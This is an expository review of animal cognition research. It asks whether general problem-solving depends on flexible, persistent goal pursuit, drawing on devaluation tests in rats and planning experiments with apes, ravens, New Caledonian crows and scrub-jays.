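# Does general intelligence need flexible goal pursuit? The evidence from independently evolved animal minds

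## The question, the terms and the tests

Comparative cognition is the study of how animals of different species take in, store and act on information. Researchers in this field have found that apes, crows, octopuses and bees, which are on widely separated branches of the evolutionary tree, can each solve some problems they have never met before. These animals also pursue things, mainly food, and often keep trying when a first attempt fails. Psychologists and philosophers have not settled whether the ability to solve new problems depends on this kind of pursuit. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also study the question because they want to know whether a machine that can solve any problem must have goals.

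General problem-solving means solving new problems of many kinds, including kinds for which neither evolution nor training prepared the solver. A spider's web, however well built, is not by itself evidence of general problem-solving, because it solves only one problem and the spider inherited the solution.

The coupling claim is that general problem-solving cannot exist, or cannot develop far, without flexible and persistent goal pursuit. The reasoning is roughly that a new problem has no ready-made answer, so the solver has to try something, see that it has failed, try something else and not give up too soon. It is hard to see how anything could do that without some sense of the outcome it is after.

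The separation claim holds that general intelligence and flexible goal pursuit are distinct abilities. On this view, they evolved together because an intelligent animal that did not seek food would have left no offspring, but another process could produce one without the other. A possible example is an AI system that applies its abilities to the tasks it receives but has no standing goals of its own. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this responsive agency.

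The coupling claim is that general intelligence needs flexible goal pursuit, not that flexible goal pursuit needs general intelligence. A broad problem-solver without flexible goal pursuit would therefore count against it, but a rat that pursues food flexibly and can solve very few kinds of problem does not. Finding that every clever animal pursues goals would fit both the coupling claim and the separation claim, since both predict this for animals. Choosing between them therefore depends more on details such as whether the two abilities rise and fall together across species, and whether an animal's solutions draw on its knowledge of what it wants.

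### Why a definition of intelligence cannot settle it

One quick way to end the dispute is to define intelligence so that one side wins. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed a number of expert definitions into a single one: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave it a mathematical form. The intelligence of an agent π is

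Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to collect in it, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The sum runs over all environments a program could generate, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler ones more weight. An agent that pursues no goals collects reward only by accident, so it scores badly. If intelligence means this score, the coupling claim is true by definition, and no animal experiment could refute it.

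(Strictly, even this definition leaves a gap. The score depends on the reward and on nothing else. As *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out, definitions of this kind appear to concern only the final outcome and not the process behind it. An enormous stock of fixed responses could in principle collect the reward too. So the definition guarantees success at reaching goals, and someone who wants to get from there to flexible goal pursuit needs a further argument.)

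This problem arises in current animal research. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, survey work on macaques, ferrets, crows, octopuses, bees and flies, and adopt Legg and Hutter's definition for coherence. That is reasonable for a survey, but using a definition that includes goals would assume the answer to the question here. Other works make goals part of intelligence even more openly. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists motivation among four properties that make an agent intelligent, and simply asserts that problem-solving is a goal-directed use of reasoning. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) starts from a phrase attributed to the psychologist William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", and finds flexible problem-solving in single cells.

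A definition can just as easily favour the opposite answer. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. This definition does not depend on what the system wants. The choice of definition can also change the verdict on a real case. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 already had general intelligence against five families of definition. One family supported the claim, three did not, and one left it undecided for lack of evidence.

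So problem-solving needs its own measure that does not refer to goals. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* quotes an older definition that comes close, "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". A researcher can apply it by counting the kinds of new problem an animal solves and assessing how much each differs from anything the animal has met before. The researcher can then test goal pursuit separately.

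This separation is never complete in animals. As Legg and Hutter note, nobody can explain to an animal what its goal is. Experimenters guide it with food instead, so a test of whether it can solve the task also tests whether it can learn what the task is. An animal that doesn't want the food leaves the puzzle alone and scores zero, however capable it may be, so the test can't distinguish a capable animal that wants nothing from an incapable one. Food-rewarded tests are therefore biased towards showing the two abilities together, as the coupling claim predicts.

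### Reaching an outcome, choosing it and sticking to it

"Goal" covers too much in everyday speech, so three terms are necessary.

Goal-oriented behaviour is behaviour that reliably ends in a certain outcome, whether or not the animal represents that outcome. For example, a person blinks when dust flies at their eye, and this protects the eye without the person having to think about it. Seed, Clayton and colleagues make the same point about choice in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*: animals can pick the better of two options from past experience without knowing what they want or how to get it. Every solution to a problem ends in some outcome, so neither side disputes that the two abilities always go together in this thin sense.

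An agent pursues goals flexibly if it chooses actions based on what it knows they will lead to and how much it currently wants that outcome, and if it tries another way when one fails. For example, if the coffee machine is broken, a host making coffee for a guest boils water in a pan instead. If the guest then asks for tea, the host stops making coffee.

Persistent goal pursuit means keeping a goal despite delay, distraction and failed attempts. For example, a person who has lost a house key searches two coats, answers the telephone, resumes the search and tries the car the next morning. Flexibility does not guarantee persistence, since a person making coffee could be perfectly flexible and still forget about it when the telephone rang. Repetition alone does not qualify as persistent goal pursuit, because a fly can beat against a windowpane for an hour without showing that it has a goal.

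Flexible goal pursuit requires separate knowledge of what an action does and what its result is worth, so that either can change without the other. Some philosophers doubt that most animals have this division. Danón (2026) surveys the debate in *Animal Thought* and describes Ruth Millikan's view that many animals, perhaps all, have only "pushmi-pullyu representations", which both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. The animal acts on such a representation directly, without combining a belief with a desire. Such an animal could show superb goal-oriented behaviour, but it seemingly could not combine an old fact about an action with a new fact about a food, learned at another time and place, and act on the combination at once.

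### The lever and the chain

Experimenters can test whether an animal can do that. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) traces the test to a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Adams and Dickinson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some of the rats then ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, while others had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, those whose illness had been paired with the pellets pressed it less than the others.

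In the devaluation test, the experimenter lowers the value of a reward after training and sees whether the animal immediately works less for it. A later version with two actions is more informative.

1. A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever brings food pellets and that pulling a chain brings a sugar solution.
2. The experimenter makes one of the two foods less attractive, say the pellets. The rat may eat pellets until it is full of them, or eat some and then fall ill. It has no chance to press or pull in connection with this.
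3. The rat gets the lever and the chain together. Neither now produces anything.

If a rat knows that pressing brings pellets and pulling brings a different food, it should press less but keep pulling once it no longer wants pellets. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes this result in rats after free feeding, and Robert Rescorla found it in the 1990s after a single bout of illness. The second action serves as a control, because a rat that merely felt full or unwell would press and pull less.

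The test in step 3 only works without rewards. If presses still produced pellets, the rat would taste something it now disliked and learn to press less, whether or not it had known beforehand what the lever produced. Without pellets, it can rely only on what it learned earlier. One of the 2005 experiments shows why this matters. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in a fixed order, and the second produced sucrose. Half received the lithium injection straight after the sucrose session and half six hours later, too late to spoil the taste. In the unrewarded test, the rats injected straight away performed less of the second action only. When sucrose was available again, they soon cut back on both.

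The results of this test can mislead in two ways. In several experiments, Balleine and Dickinson found that rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness and so discovered that they now disliked it. An animal can therefore fail the test because it has not yet learned that it dislikes the food, even if it understands what the lever does. Rescorla's rats needed no second taste. Balleine and colleagues favour the explanation that actions performed right next to the food are partly controlled by a simpler process, a learned attraction to whatever signals food, which weakens directly when the food loses its appeal. An animal can therefore also pass because this attraction has weakened, without understanding what its action does, particularly when the action is close to the food dish.

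A careful experimenter also checks that the food lost its value. Fresno, Parkes and colleagues (2019), in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, offered their rats both foods after the test and confirmed that the rats ate less of the one they had already filled up on. They then swapped the foods that the two levers produced, trained the rats for five more sessions and repeated the test. Rats in the comparison group adjusted to the swap. Other rats had undergone surgery that cut communication between part of the frontal cortex and a small nucleus of the thalamus. These rats had passed the first test, but after the swap they pressed both levers about equally. A rat can evidently know what an action brings and still fail to revise that knowledge when the outcome changes.

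### Habits, and whether the action still matters

If devaluing a reward doesn't change what an animal does, psychologists usually call the behavior a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a rat that keeps pressing a lever for a pellet it would refuse if offered. The standard explanation is that the animal has learned a direct link between the situation and the response, so the response no longer depends on the food's value. This is an example of an associative account, which explains behavior by learned links between cues, actions and rewards, without any representation of a future event. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it does depend on its expected result.

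Practice tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Some mice had two daily sessions on the final training schedule, and the rest had seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink its fill of the flavour it had worked for, and before another, it could drink a different flavour. The mice with two sessions pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one, while those with seven sessions showed no detectable difference between the tests.

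How quickly habits form depends on the circumstances. Bouton's group trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone and found them still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about a thousand rewarded presses, whereas other procedures had produced habits after about 360. In that experiment only half the tones had brought food, and when every tone did, the rats formed habits. Bouton suspects that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. Even after a habit has formed, an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, gives the example of an absent-minded driver who sees a police car in the mirror and at once starts to drive with care.

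A mouse may press the same lever to pursue a goal in its first week and out of habit in its second, and an observer who saw only the pressing could not tell the difference. This is a problem for anyone who studies clever animals in the wild.

The devaluation test concerns the value of the outcome. A second procedure, contingency degradation, tests whether the animal understands that its own action produces that outcome. Balleine describes it using two probabilities: p(O|A), the chance of the outcome when the animal acts, and p(O|no A), the chance when it does not. In ordinary training, pressing a lever brings a pellet with some probability and waiting brings nothing. The experimenter then adds free pellets until the two probabilities are equal. For example, if a pellet follows 5 per cent of presses, the rat now also gets one in 5 per cent of the moments when it leaves the lever alone. A press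 is as likely to be followed by a pellet as before, so if pellets merely strengthened the response that came before them, the rat should keep pressing. But pressing no longer raises the chance of a pellet, and goal-directed rats press less. When two actions earn different foods, the rats cut back only on the action that no longer affects whether they get its food.

If the free pellets come even more often, pressing reduces the amount of food the animal gets. Manusky and colleagues ran an extreme version in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the briefly trained ones and so got fewer drinks.

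Seed and colleagues, following Dickinson, call behaviour goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both the value of the outcome and the causal link between action and outcome. They mention that honeybee navigation fits this definition badly. A lost bee that recognises a landmark can work out a direction and distance it has never flown and set off for the hive. No learned response explains the new route, yet it seems unlikely that the bee understands its flying as a cause. Play and exploration also fit badly when they come from intrinsic motivation, a drive to explore, play or learn that needs no outside reward, because an experimenter then has no such reward to devalue.

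### Separate lineages as separate evidence

Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, and the textbook example is the wing. Bat, bird and insect wings all produce lift, but a bat's wing consists of lengthened fingers, a bird's of a modified forelimb, and an insect's of outgrowths of its outer skeleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the tool use of humans and chimpanzees as a likely homology, since the two species shared an ancestor only 6 to 8 million years ago.

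The lineages that matter here split much earlier. Mammals and birds diverged about 320 million years ago. The split that separated vertebrates from insects and from cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, happened over 550 million years ago.

Each independent origin counts as a separate piece of evidence because shared ancestry cannot explain why the same abilities occur together in each lineage. Suppose that problem-solving and flexible goal pursuit were unrelated, and that a lineage of good problem-solvers had an even chance of pursuing goals flexibly. Finding both abilities in five species of ape would not be very surprising, because the species may have inherited both from a common ancestor and would then count as only one case. If apes, crows and octopuses each evolved the two abilities separately, they would count as three cases, and the chance of all three pursuing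 goals flexibly would be one in eight.

The calculation fails if the common ancestor already had some form of goal pursuit. A low probability also counts only against coincidence, which nobody is defending. Under the separation claim, the pattern has a common cause, which is that natural selection rewarded feeding and breeding in every one of these lineages and so made goal pursuit more likely than a fair coin toss would imply.

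Convergence is also hard to establish for minds. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that calling a mental trait convergent takes more evidence than calling it homologous. A claim of convergence usually treats the trait as a solution to a fixed problem in the environment, but animals and their ways of life shape each other. Researchers also seldom know how development and resources constrained an animal's ancestors.

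Similar behaviour in different lineages may come from different processes. Seed and colleagues describe starlings that learned to peck a blue key when hungry, for food after 15 seconds, and a red key when partly fed, for food after 10 seconds. Later the birds preferred the blue key, although the timing of their pecks showed that they knew both delays. Locusts likewise prefer a smell they met when hungrier. The starlings seem to attach extra value to their memory of the option they learned when hungrier. In locusts, hunger apparently changes how the smell receptors themselves respond, so that the odour seems stronger.

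## Great apes and ravens: choosing a tool or token for later

Apes and crows are the best-known example of distantly related animals that behave alike. In 2004, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton proposed that great apes and corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, had separately evolved the same mental abilities: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and foresight. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009) reviewed the proposal in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes* and asked at what level the two groups had converged. In *Apes Versus Corvids in a Support Task*, Albiach-Serrano, Bugnyar and Call write that little is known about whether the mechanisms converged or only the behaviour.

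Most of the argument has been about foresight. To plan, an animal has to keep in mind an outcome it cannot see and choose an action for the result it will bring. Both are parts of persistent and flexible goal pursuit. If its species never meets the task in the wild, the animal is also solving a new kind of problem. Good evidence of planning on such tasks in both great apes and ravens would therefore show problem-solving and goal pursuit together in two lineages that separated long ago.

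The standard experiment is the spoon test, named after a folktale retold by the psychologist Endel Tulving. A girl dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon, and the next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes if it picks up a tool for later use, at a time and place where the tool is useless.

### Apes that carried a tool away and back

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave bonobos and orangutans a test of this kind. Scientific American reported that they first trained five of each species to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. In the test, the ape could see the apparatus but not reach it, and could choose among four objects, only one of which worked. After a few minutes, the experimenters led the ape into a waiting room and removed any objects it had left behind. An hour later, the ape could return and use what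 it had taken with it.

The ape therefore had to choose the right tool, carry it out and carry it back. According to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, the apes returned with a suitable tool and got the food about 30 per cent of the time. An ape that chose at random among the four objects and always carried its choice both ways would succeed 25 per cent of the time, but one that sometimes forgot to carry anything would do worse. Mulcahy and Call judged the apes' performance to be above baseline.

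Some apes did much better than average. An orangutan named Dokana brought the right tool in 15 of 16 trials. With a longer, overnight delay of 14 hours, she succeeded in 7 of 11 trials and a bonobo named Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12. Dokana also came back at least once with the wrong tool and reshaped it until it worked. In a third experiment, the tool was a hook, and the apes still succeeded when they had to choose it without seeing the apparatus, so the sight of the apparatus cannot have prompted their choice.

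The fourth experiment was a control with apes that had not taken part in the others. As Johan Lind, a zoologist at Stockholm University, describes it, an ape that came back with the hook now received the food without having to use it. If the earlier apes had merely learned that carrying the hook earns food, these new ones should have learned it too. They returned with it in only 2 of 16 trials, and two of the four never tried. (Science News' *Mental Leap* describes the control differently: the experimenters took the grapes away, so that the apes had no reason to bring the tool. On that description a low score shows only that apes do not carry tools for fun.)

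Mulcahy and Call concluded that the beginnings of planning evolved before 14 million years ago, when the last common ancestor of all living great apes lived. If they are right, bonobos and orangutans count as one case of planning, not two.

### Ravens with stones and tokens

Corvids provide a possible second case. Earlier experiments had shown that jays plan for later needs when they store food, but critics could argue that jays have a specialised instinct for storing. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore tested ravens on tool use and bartering, for which they have no such instinct. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen wild ravens barter.

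Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, a raven learned in a few trials that a stone of a certain size would release food from a box, and it had time to discover that some other objects would not. The next day it was shown the baited box but had no stone, and the experimenters then took the box away. An hour later, in another place, the raven could pick one object from a tray that held the stone and three of the useless objects. The experimenters brought the box back 15 minutes after that.

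In the bartering task, the raven first exchanged a token, a bottle cap, for food 35 times. Someone with whom it had never bartered then offered it three trays in a row to choose from, so the sight of a trading partner could not explain its choices. The bartering experimenter appeared 15 minutes later.

The ravens chose the stone in 50 of 56 trials and the token in 143 of 144. They later exchanged about 78 per cent of the tokens they chose. Further experiments lengthened the delay or added to the tray a small piece of food, which the raven could eat at once if it gave up the stone or token. The table gives the share of trials in which the ravens chose the right object. The rows are in the order the experiments took place, which differs from the paper's numbering.

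| Delay before use | Small food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

A raven that chose at random would be right in 25 per cent of trials when the small food was not on the tray and in 20 per cent when it was. When the tray held the small food but neither the stone nor the token, every raven took the food every time, so they did want it.

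Kabadayi and Osvath rely mainly on two results. First, on the initial trial of each task, before a raven could have learned anything from the test itself, the ravens chose correctly in all eight cases and used the object successfully in six. Second, the ravens chose the stone over the food more often when they would be able to use it soon (compare the second and last rows of the table). If the ravens had simply treasured the stone, they argue, the delay should have made no difference, so this result suggests that the ravens took the time into account. They conclude that ravens plan at least as well as apes in the tool task and better in the bartering task.

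### How a stone can become rewarding

Critics soon offered an associative account. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf argued in 2017 that simpler explanations than planning might account for the raven results. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, argued more bluntly that the experiment does not demonstrate planning and that researchers should test the alternatives explicitly. The main worry is that training had made the stone and the token more valuable to the ravens than anything else on the tray, so a raven might pick the stone because it liked it, without thinking of the box.

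Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this worry into a working model and ran it through the training and test schedules of both studies. The model stores two kinds of number. The first, v, is the learned value of performing a particular action in a particular situation. The second, w, is the learned value of being in a situation at all. Suppose that an animal in situation S performs action B and finds itself in situation S′. It then updates both numbers:

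Δv(S→B) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of the new situation, which is high for food and zero for a plastic box, and α is the speed of learning. Each update moves the old number part of the way towards what the animal has just experienced. Because w(S′) appears in both equations, a situation that regularly comes before food acquires value of its own and can then reward whatever led to it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Dog trainers use it when they pair a clicker with food and later reward the dog with the click alone.

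In the tool task, the chain is to see the stone, take it, face the box, drop the stone in and eat. Lind set α to 0.2, the value of the food to 6 and the starting value of every action to 1. With those settings, but without Lind's small penalty for each action, learning goes as follows.

1. On the first training run, taking the stone leads to a box that has no value yet, so the value of taking it falls from 1 to 0.8. Dropping the stone in then brings food, and the value of facing the box rises from 0 to 1.2.
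2. On the second run, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2. The value of taking it rises to 0.88, and the box rises to 2.16.
3. After eight runs, about the amount of training the ravens had, taking the stone is worth roughly 3.1.
4. Meanwhile, taking a useless object has brought nothing. After five such disappointments, the number Lind assumed, its value is about 0.33.

In the model, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(βv), where β controls how strongly the better option is favoured. With these values and Lind's β of 1, an animal that takes one of the four objects on its first test trial takes the stone about 85 per cent of the time, although nothing in the model represents the box coming back.

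Delays hardly affect the result. A raven remembers overnight what it learned about a stone, just as a dog remembers which basket its toys go in. Seventeen hours is a long time to hold an intention, but learned preferences usually last much longer.

The same process can produce apparent self-control. In the simulation, the small food was worth 2 and the value of a well-trained token approaches 6, so the model chooses the token. Lind also ran a simpler version without w, in which only immediate rewards count. That version never learned to take the stone and gradually shifted to the small food. The results therefore rule out the simplest associative account.

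Lind simulated 500 animals for each study, and the model reproduced the main trends, including that the ravens did better than the apes. The ravens had more training, and only they had a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. The comparison between species is therefore partly a comparison of training schedules, which makes it weaker evidence that ravens are better than apes at bartering.

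The simulation didn't fully match the animals' results. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones. With the token, the simulated ravens almost never took the small food, whereas the real ones took it in about a quarter of the trials. The model did worst on the apes' control experiment. Lind also had to guess the starting values and the relative worth of the foods, since neither study had measured them. The simulation shows that this kind of learning could be enough to produce these results, but not that ravens and apes learn this way.

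If they do, the tests demonstrate goal-oriented behaviour but not flexible goal pursuit. The numbers v and w record how good things have been, but not which food made them good. If such an animal ate its fill of the reward after training, it would still value taking the stone as much as before, so it would fail the devaluation test. Neither the ape study nor the raven study included that test. Both also rewarded correct choices throughout, whereas Lind recommends testing without rewards, as in the lever experiments with rats.

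### What the controls rule out

On the first trial, the ravens had not yet experienced the delay or the consequences of choosing from a tray, so they could not have learned the right choice from earlier trials. Ravens choosing at random would have had about a one in 65,000 chance of making eight correct choices out of eight, but the critics never suggested that the choices were random. The ravens had already learned the stone's value in training, before the first trial.

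The small food on the tray shows how much the ravens valued the stone and the token. It leaves open why they did.

The experiment without a delay rules out a fixed value, as intended. In Lind's model, however, values grow with experience, and this experiment came last, after dozens of rewarded trials. Each correct choice also brought an immediate reward. The simulated ravens improved in this experiment too, without any sense of time.

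The apes' results in the control experiment are harder to explain by association, because the model predicted more hook-carrying than the apes showed. Lind suggests that the link between the hook and the food was less clear in that experiment, since the food came long after the ape had picked up the hook and the ape didn't use the hook to get it. This explanation is possible, but it was proposed after the results were known. The experiment had only four apes, two of which never tried, so the result is weak evidence for either side.

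In a 2018 reply to their critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that one cannot currently perceive, in a domain for which one has no predisposition. Lind quotes this definition, and his model satisfies it. So part of the disagreement is over the word "planning". If it means only that present choices serve later needs, then both ravens and a short computer program plan.

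In the crow study described below, Boeckle and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers showed children a problem and then offered them two objects. Both had been valuable, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered which problem they had seen. They could have passed an ordinary spoon test by choosing whichever object they valued most.

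### Crows with several useful tools

Researchers can address this problem by putting several valuable tools on the tray and changing which one will be needed. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) ran a preregistered test of this kind in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team included both believers in animal planning and doubters such as Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study.

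The experiment began with nine wild-caught crows and three pairs of tools and devices. A stick got food out of a tube, a stone collapsed a platform inside a box, and a hook went into the slot of a dispenser. Three crows failed to learn to use the tools and dropped out. The other six then learned the steps of a trial, using only the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose among the three tools, a ball and a small piece of food, and ten minutes after that the door to the tube opened.

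There were two kinds of training trial. In one, the tube held meat and the tray held apple, which crows like less, so the stick was the best choice. In the other, the tube held apple and the tray held meat, so the best choice was to eat the meat at once. Four of the six crows learned to choose correctly in both. This doesn't show that they compared the two foods, because a crow that ranked meat above the stick and the stick above apple would pass without considering what was in the tube.

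In the real test, the crows saw the platform box and the dispenser in alternating trials. They had used both devices before, but never in this sequence. The stick, which had recently earned them the most food, was now always wrong. Of the four crows, Neptune chose the right tool in 9 of 10 trials, Triton and Uranus in 7 each, and Saturn in 3. A crow choosing at random among the five items would be right in 2 trials on average. The crows may have learned in training to ignore the ball and the apple, so Boeckle and colleagues repeated the calculation as if there were only three options. Neptune, Triton and Uranus still did better than chance.

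This result answers the central objection to the raven study. A crow takes the stone after seeing the platform and leaves it after seeing the dispenser, which a single stored value for the stone cannot explain. The crow must use its memory of what it saw five minutes earlier.

The crow could use that memory without picturing the future, though. Each crow had learned in training which tool goes with which device. The memory of the dispenser might bring the hook to mind, as the word "salt" brings "pepper" to mind, and the crow would then pick the hook without expecting the door to open. Boeckle and colleagues concede that they cannot completely exclude associative learning, though they think it unlikely. As a further control, they propose removing or destroying the device in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that expects to use the hook should then take the apple, while one that merely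 links the hook with the dispenser should still take the hook. The debate continued in 2021, when the comment *New test, old problems* drew a reply from Boeckle's team, *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*.

An earlier experiment tested the same species on metatool problems, in which an animal needs one tool to reach another, which it then uses to reach food. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian crows use mental representations to solve metatool problems*, kept each stage out of sight of the others, so the crows had to remember where each tool and device was. The crows succeeded and avoided devices that would not help them reach the food. Gruber and colleagues infer that crows can plan three actions ahead. Vonk (2019), in *Sticks and stones*, calls the success impressive but argues that a possible associative explanation leaves it unclear how far, if at all, the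 crows represent future states.

The evidence improved in one way between 2006 and 2020. The newer crow experiments show that a choice can depend on a specific, remembered situation, but not that it depends on how much the crow currently wants the result.

### How differently the two brains develop

Ravens and apes perform these tasks with forebrains that look very different. A mammal's outer forebrain is mostly neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. The matching region in birds, the pallium, has no such sheet and consists largely of clusters of neurons. Bird brains are also much smaller. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) gives the weight of a corvid or parrot brain as 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee's.

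Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 bear on whether the circuits in these regions have a common origin. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the development of the pallium in chicks, mice and geckos. They found that neurons with equivalent roles in sensory circuits form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain, and concluded that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately.

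Zaremba and colleagues found, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Chickens' excitatory neurons have mostly diverged outside the region of the hippocampus, although some still resemble cells in the deep layers of mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals thus seem to have inherited many of the same cell types but organized them differently.

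These findings only partly support Emery and Clayton's proposal. They come from chickens, which are not known for planning, and mainly concern sensory circuits. They make it unlikely that apes and ravens inherited a complete planning system from a common ancestor, but they cannot show when or how corvids acquired one.

Güntürkün and colleagues propose that complex cognition may require four features shared by bird and mammal brains: a large number of neurons in the associative parts of the pallium, an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of the chemical messenger dopamine to these associative areas, and patterns of neural activity that can keep information in working memory. In birds, the prefrontal-like area is the nidopallium caudolaterale, near the back of the forebrain. Because birds and mammals evolved all four features separately, the researchers suspect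 that these features are hard to replace.

In *Abstract rule neurons in the endbrain support intelligent behaviour in corvid songbirds*, Veit and Nieder (2013) trained carrion crows to switch between two rules, choosing either the picture that matched a sample or the one that differed from it. Some neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale responded according to which rule applied, regardless of which picture the crow had seen. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys respond in much the same way.

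Dopamine is central to how vertebrates learn from reward, and it acts through brain structures far older than the forebrains of either apes or ravens. Among these are the basal ganglia, deep structures that help to select actions. Sten Grillner's group in Stockholm found that they are organised much the same way in mammals as in lampreys, jawless fish whose line split from ours more than 500 million years ago. Apes and ravens may therefore be two separate cases of advanced problem-solving built on a single inherited system for pursuing rewards. If so, they are not fully independent evidence, and the coin-toss calculation for independent lineages does not apply to them.

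### One score for two abilities

Ravens resemble apes in more than these planning tasks. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted a broad set of primate tests for ravens and found that they performed similarly to adult apes in tasks on quantities, causes, communication and learning from others. This range of tasks is evidence that ravens and apes have converged in general problem-solving behaviour, which no single spoon test could establish.

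It is much harder to say how problem-solving and goal pursuit are related within either animal, partly because researchers often define the two so that they overlap. In the thesis *Planning and inhibition in corvids*, for instance, Kabadayi (2017) describes executive functions as processes an animal uses to regulate itself to achieve a goal, and says they make cognition flexible. Like other food-rewarded tests, the experiments also measure both at once. An ape succeeds only if it knows which tool works, wants the fruit, and remembers to carry the tool both ways.

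Some incidental observations are more informative than the scores. On the ninth trial of the tool task, a raven named None found a way to open the box without the stone. Dokana reshaped a tool that did not fit. Both animals found a new means to a familiar end. Supporters of the coupling claim have such episodes in mind, because the animal kept trying to get the food and so had a chance to discover something. But neither episode was planned or had a control, and the experimenters cannot say whether the animal worked out the solution or found it by chance while handling the objects.

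Saturn, the crow that chose the right tool in only 3 of 10 trials, is weak evidence against the coupling claim. He had learned to operate all three devices and had passed the training on the sequence of events, yet he could not reliably choose a tool for later. Perhaps he could solve an immediate problem but not pursue a goal across a delay. He may instead have been inattentive, or have come to prefer the stick. Whatever the reason, he had been trained to use the devices, so his skill with them does not show the broad problem-solving without goal pursuit that would count more strongly against the claim.

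The raven Siden shows how easily a lack of motivation could be mistaken for a lack of ability. He was too afraid of the box to take part in the tool task, so he has no score for it. In the first bartering experiment, where nothing frightened him, he chose the token 36 times out of 36.

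## Jays: storing food for a later hunger

Many jays hide food when it is plentiful and eat it when it is scarce. Even if this habit is instinctive, it lets experimenters run a test that the tool and token experiments did not include. They can arrange for a jay to want one food when it hides its stores and another when it returns to them.

This test addresses the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans act for a need they do not feel at the time, as when someone who has just eaten a large dinner buys bread for breakfast. According to the hypothesis, when another animal's behaviour serves a future need, either the animal inherited the behaviour, as a migrating bird inherits its direction, or a present need prompts it. An ape that saves a tool for getting fruit does not disprove the hypothesis, because it may want the fruit the whole time.

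The hypothesis matters for persistent goal pursuit because an animal that can act only on what it wants now could not pursue a goal for longer than a single appetite lasts. It may work hard at a task while it is hungry, but it will drop the task once it has eaten.

### Rooms with and without breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues at Cambridge tested the hypothesis on western scrub-jays, a North American species. They used eight birds and three rooms, according to National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*. Amodio, Brea and colleagues describe the procedure in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (2021). On six mornings in a row, each jay spent two hours in one of two rooms, only one of which ever held food at that time. For the rest of the day the jay could eat freely. On the sixth evening it could enter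 both rooms and, for the only time in the experiment, store food there. The jays stored more food in the room where they had gone without breakfast.

Because the birds stored food only once, they could not have learned the right choice from storing it before. Their appetite that evening was the same whichever room they chose, so appetite alone cannot explain the preference. But a room where a jay had repeatedly gone hungry may have made it feel hungry again, leading it to store more there. The second experiment makes this less likely. Both rooms offered breakfast, but each had a different food. When the jays could store both foods, they tended to put in each room the food it had lacked.

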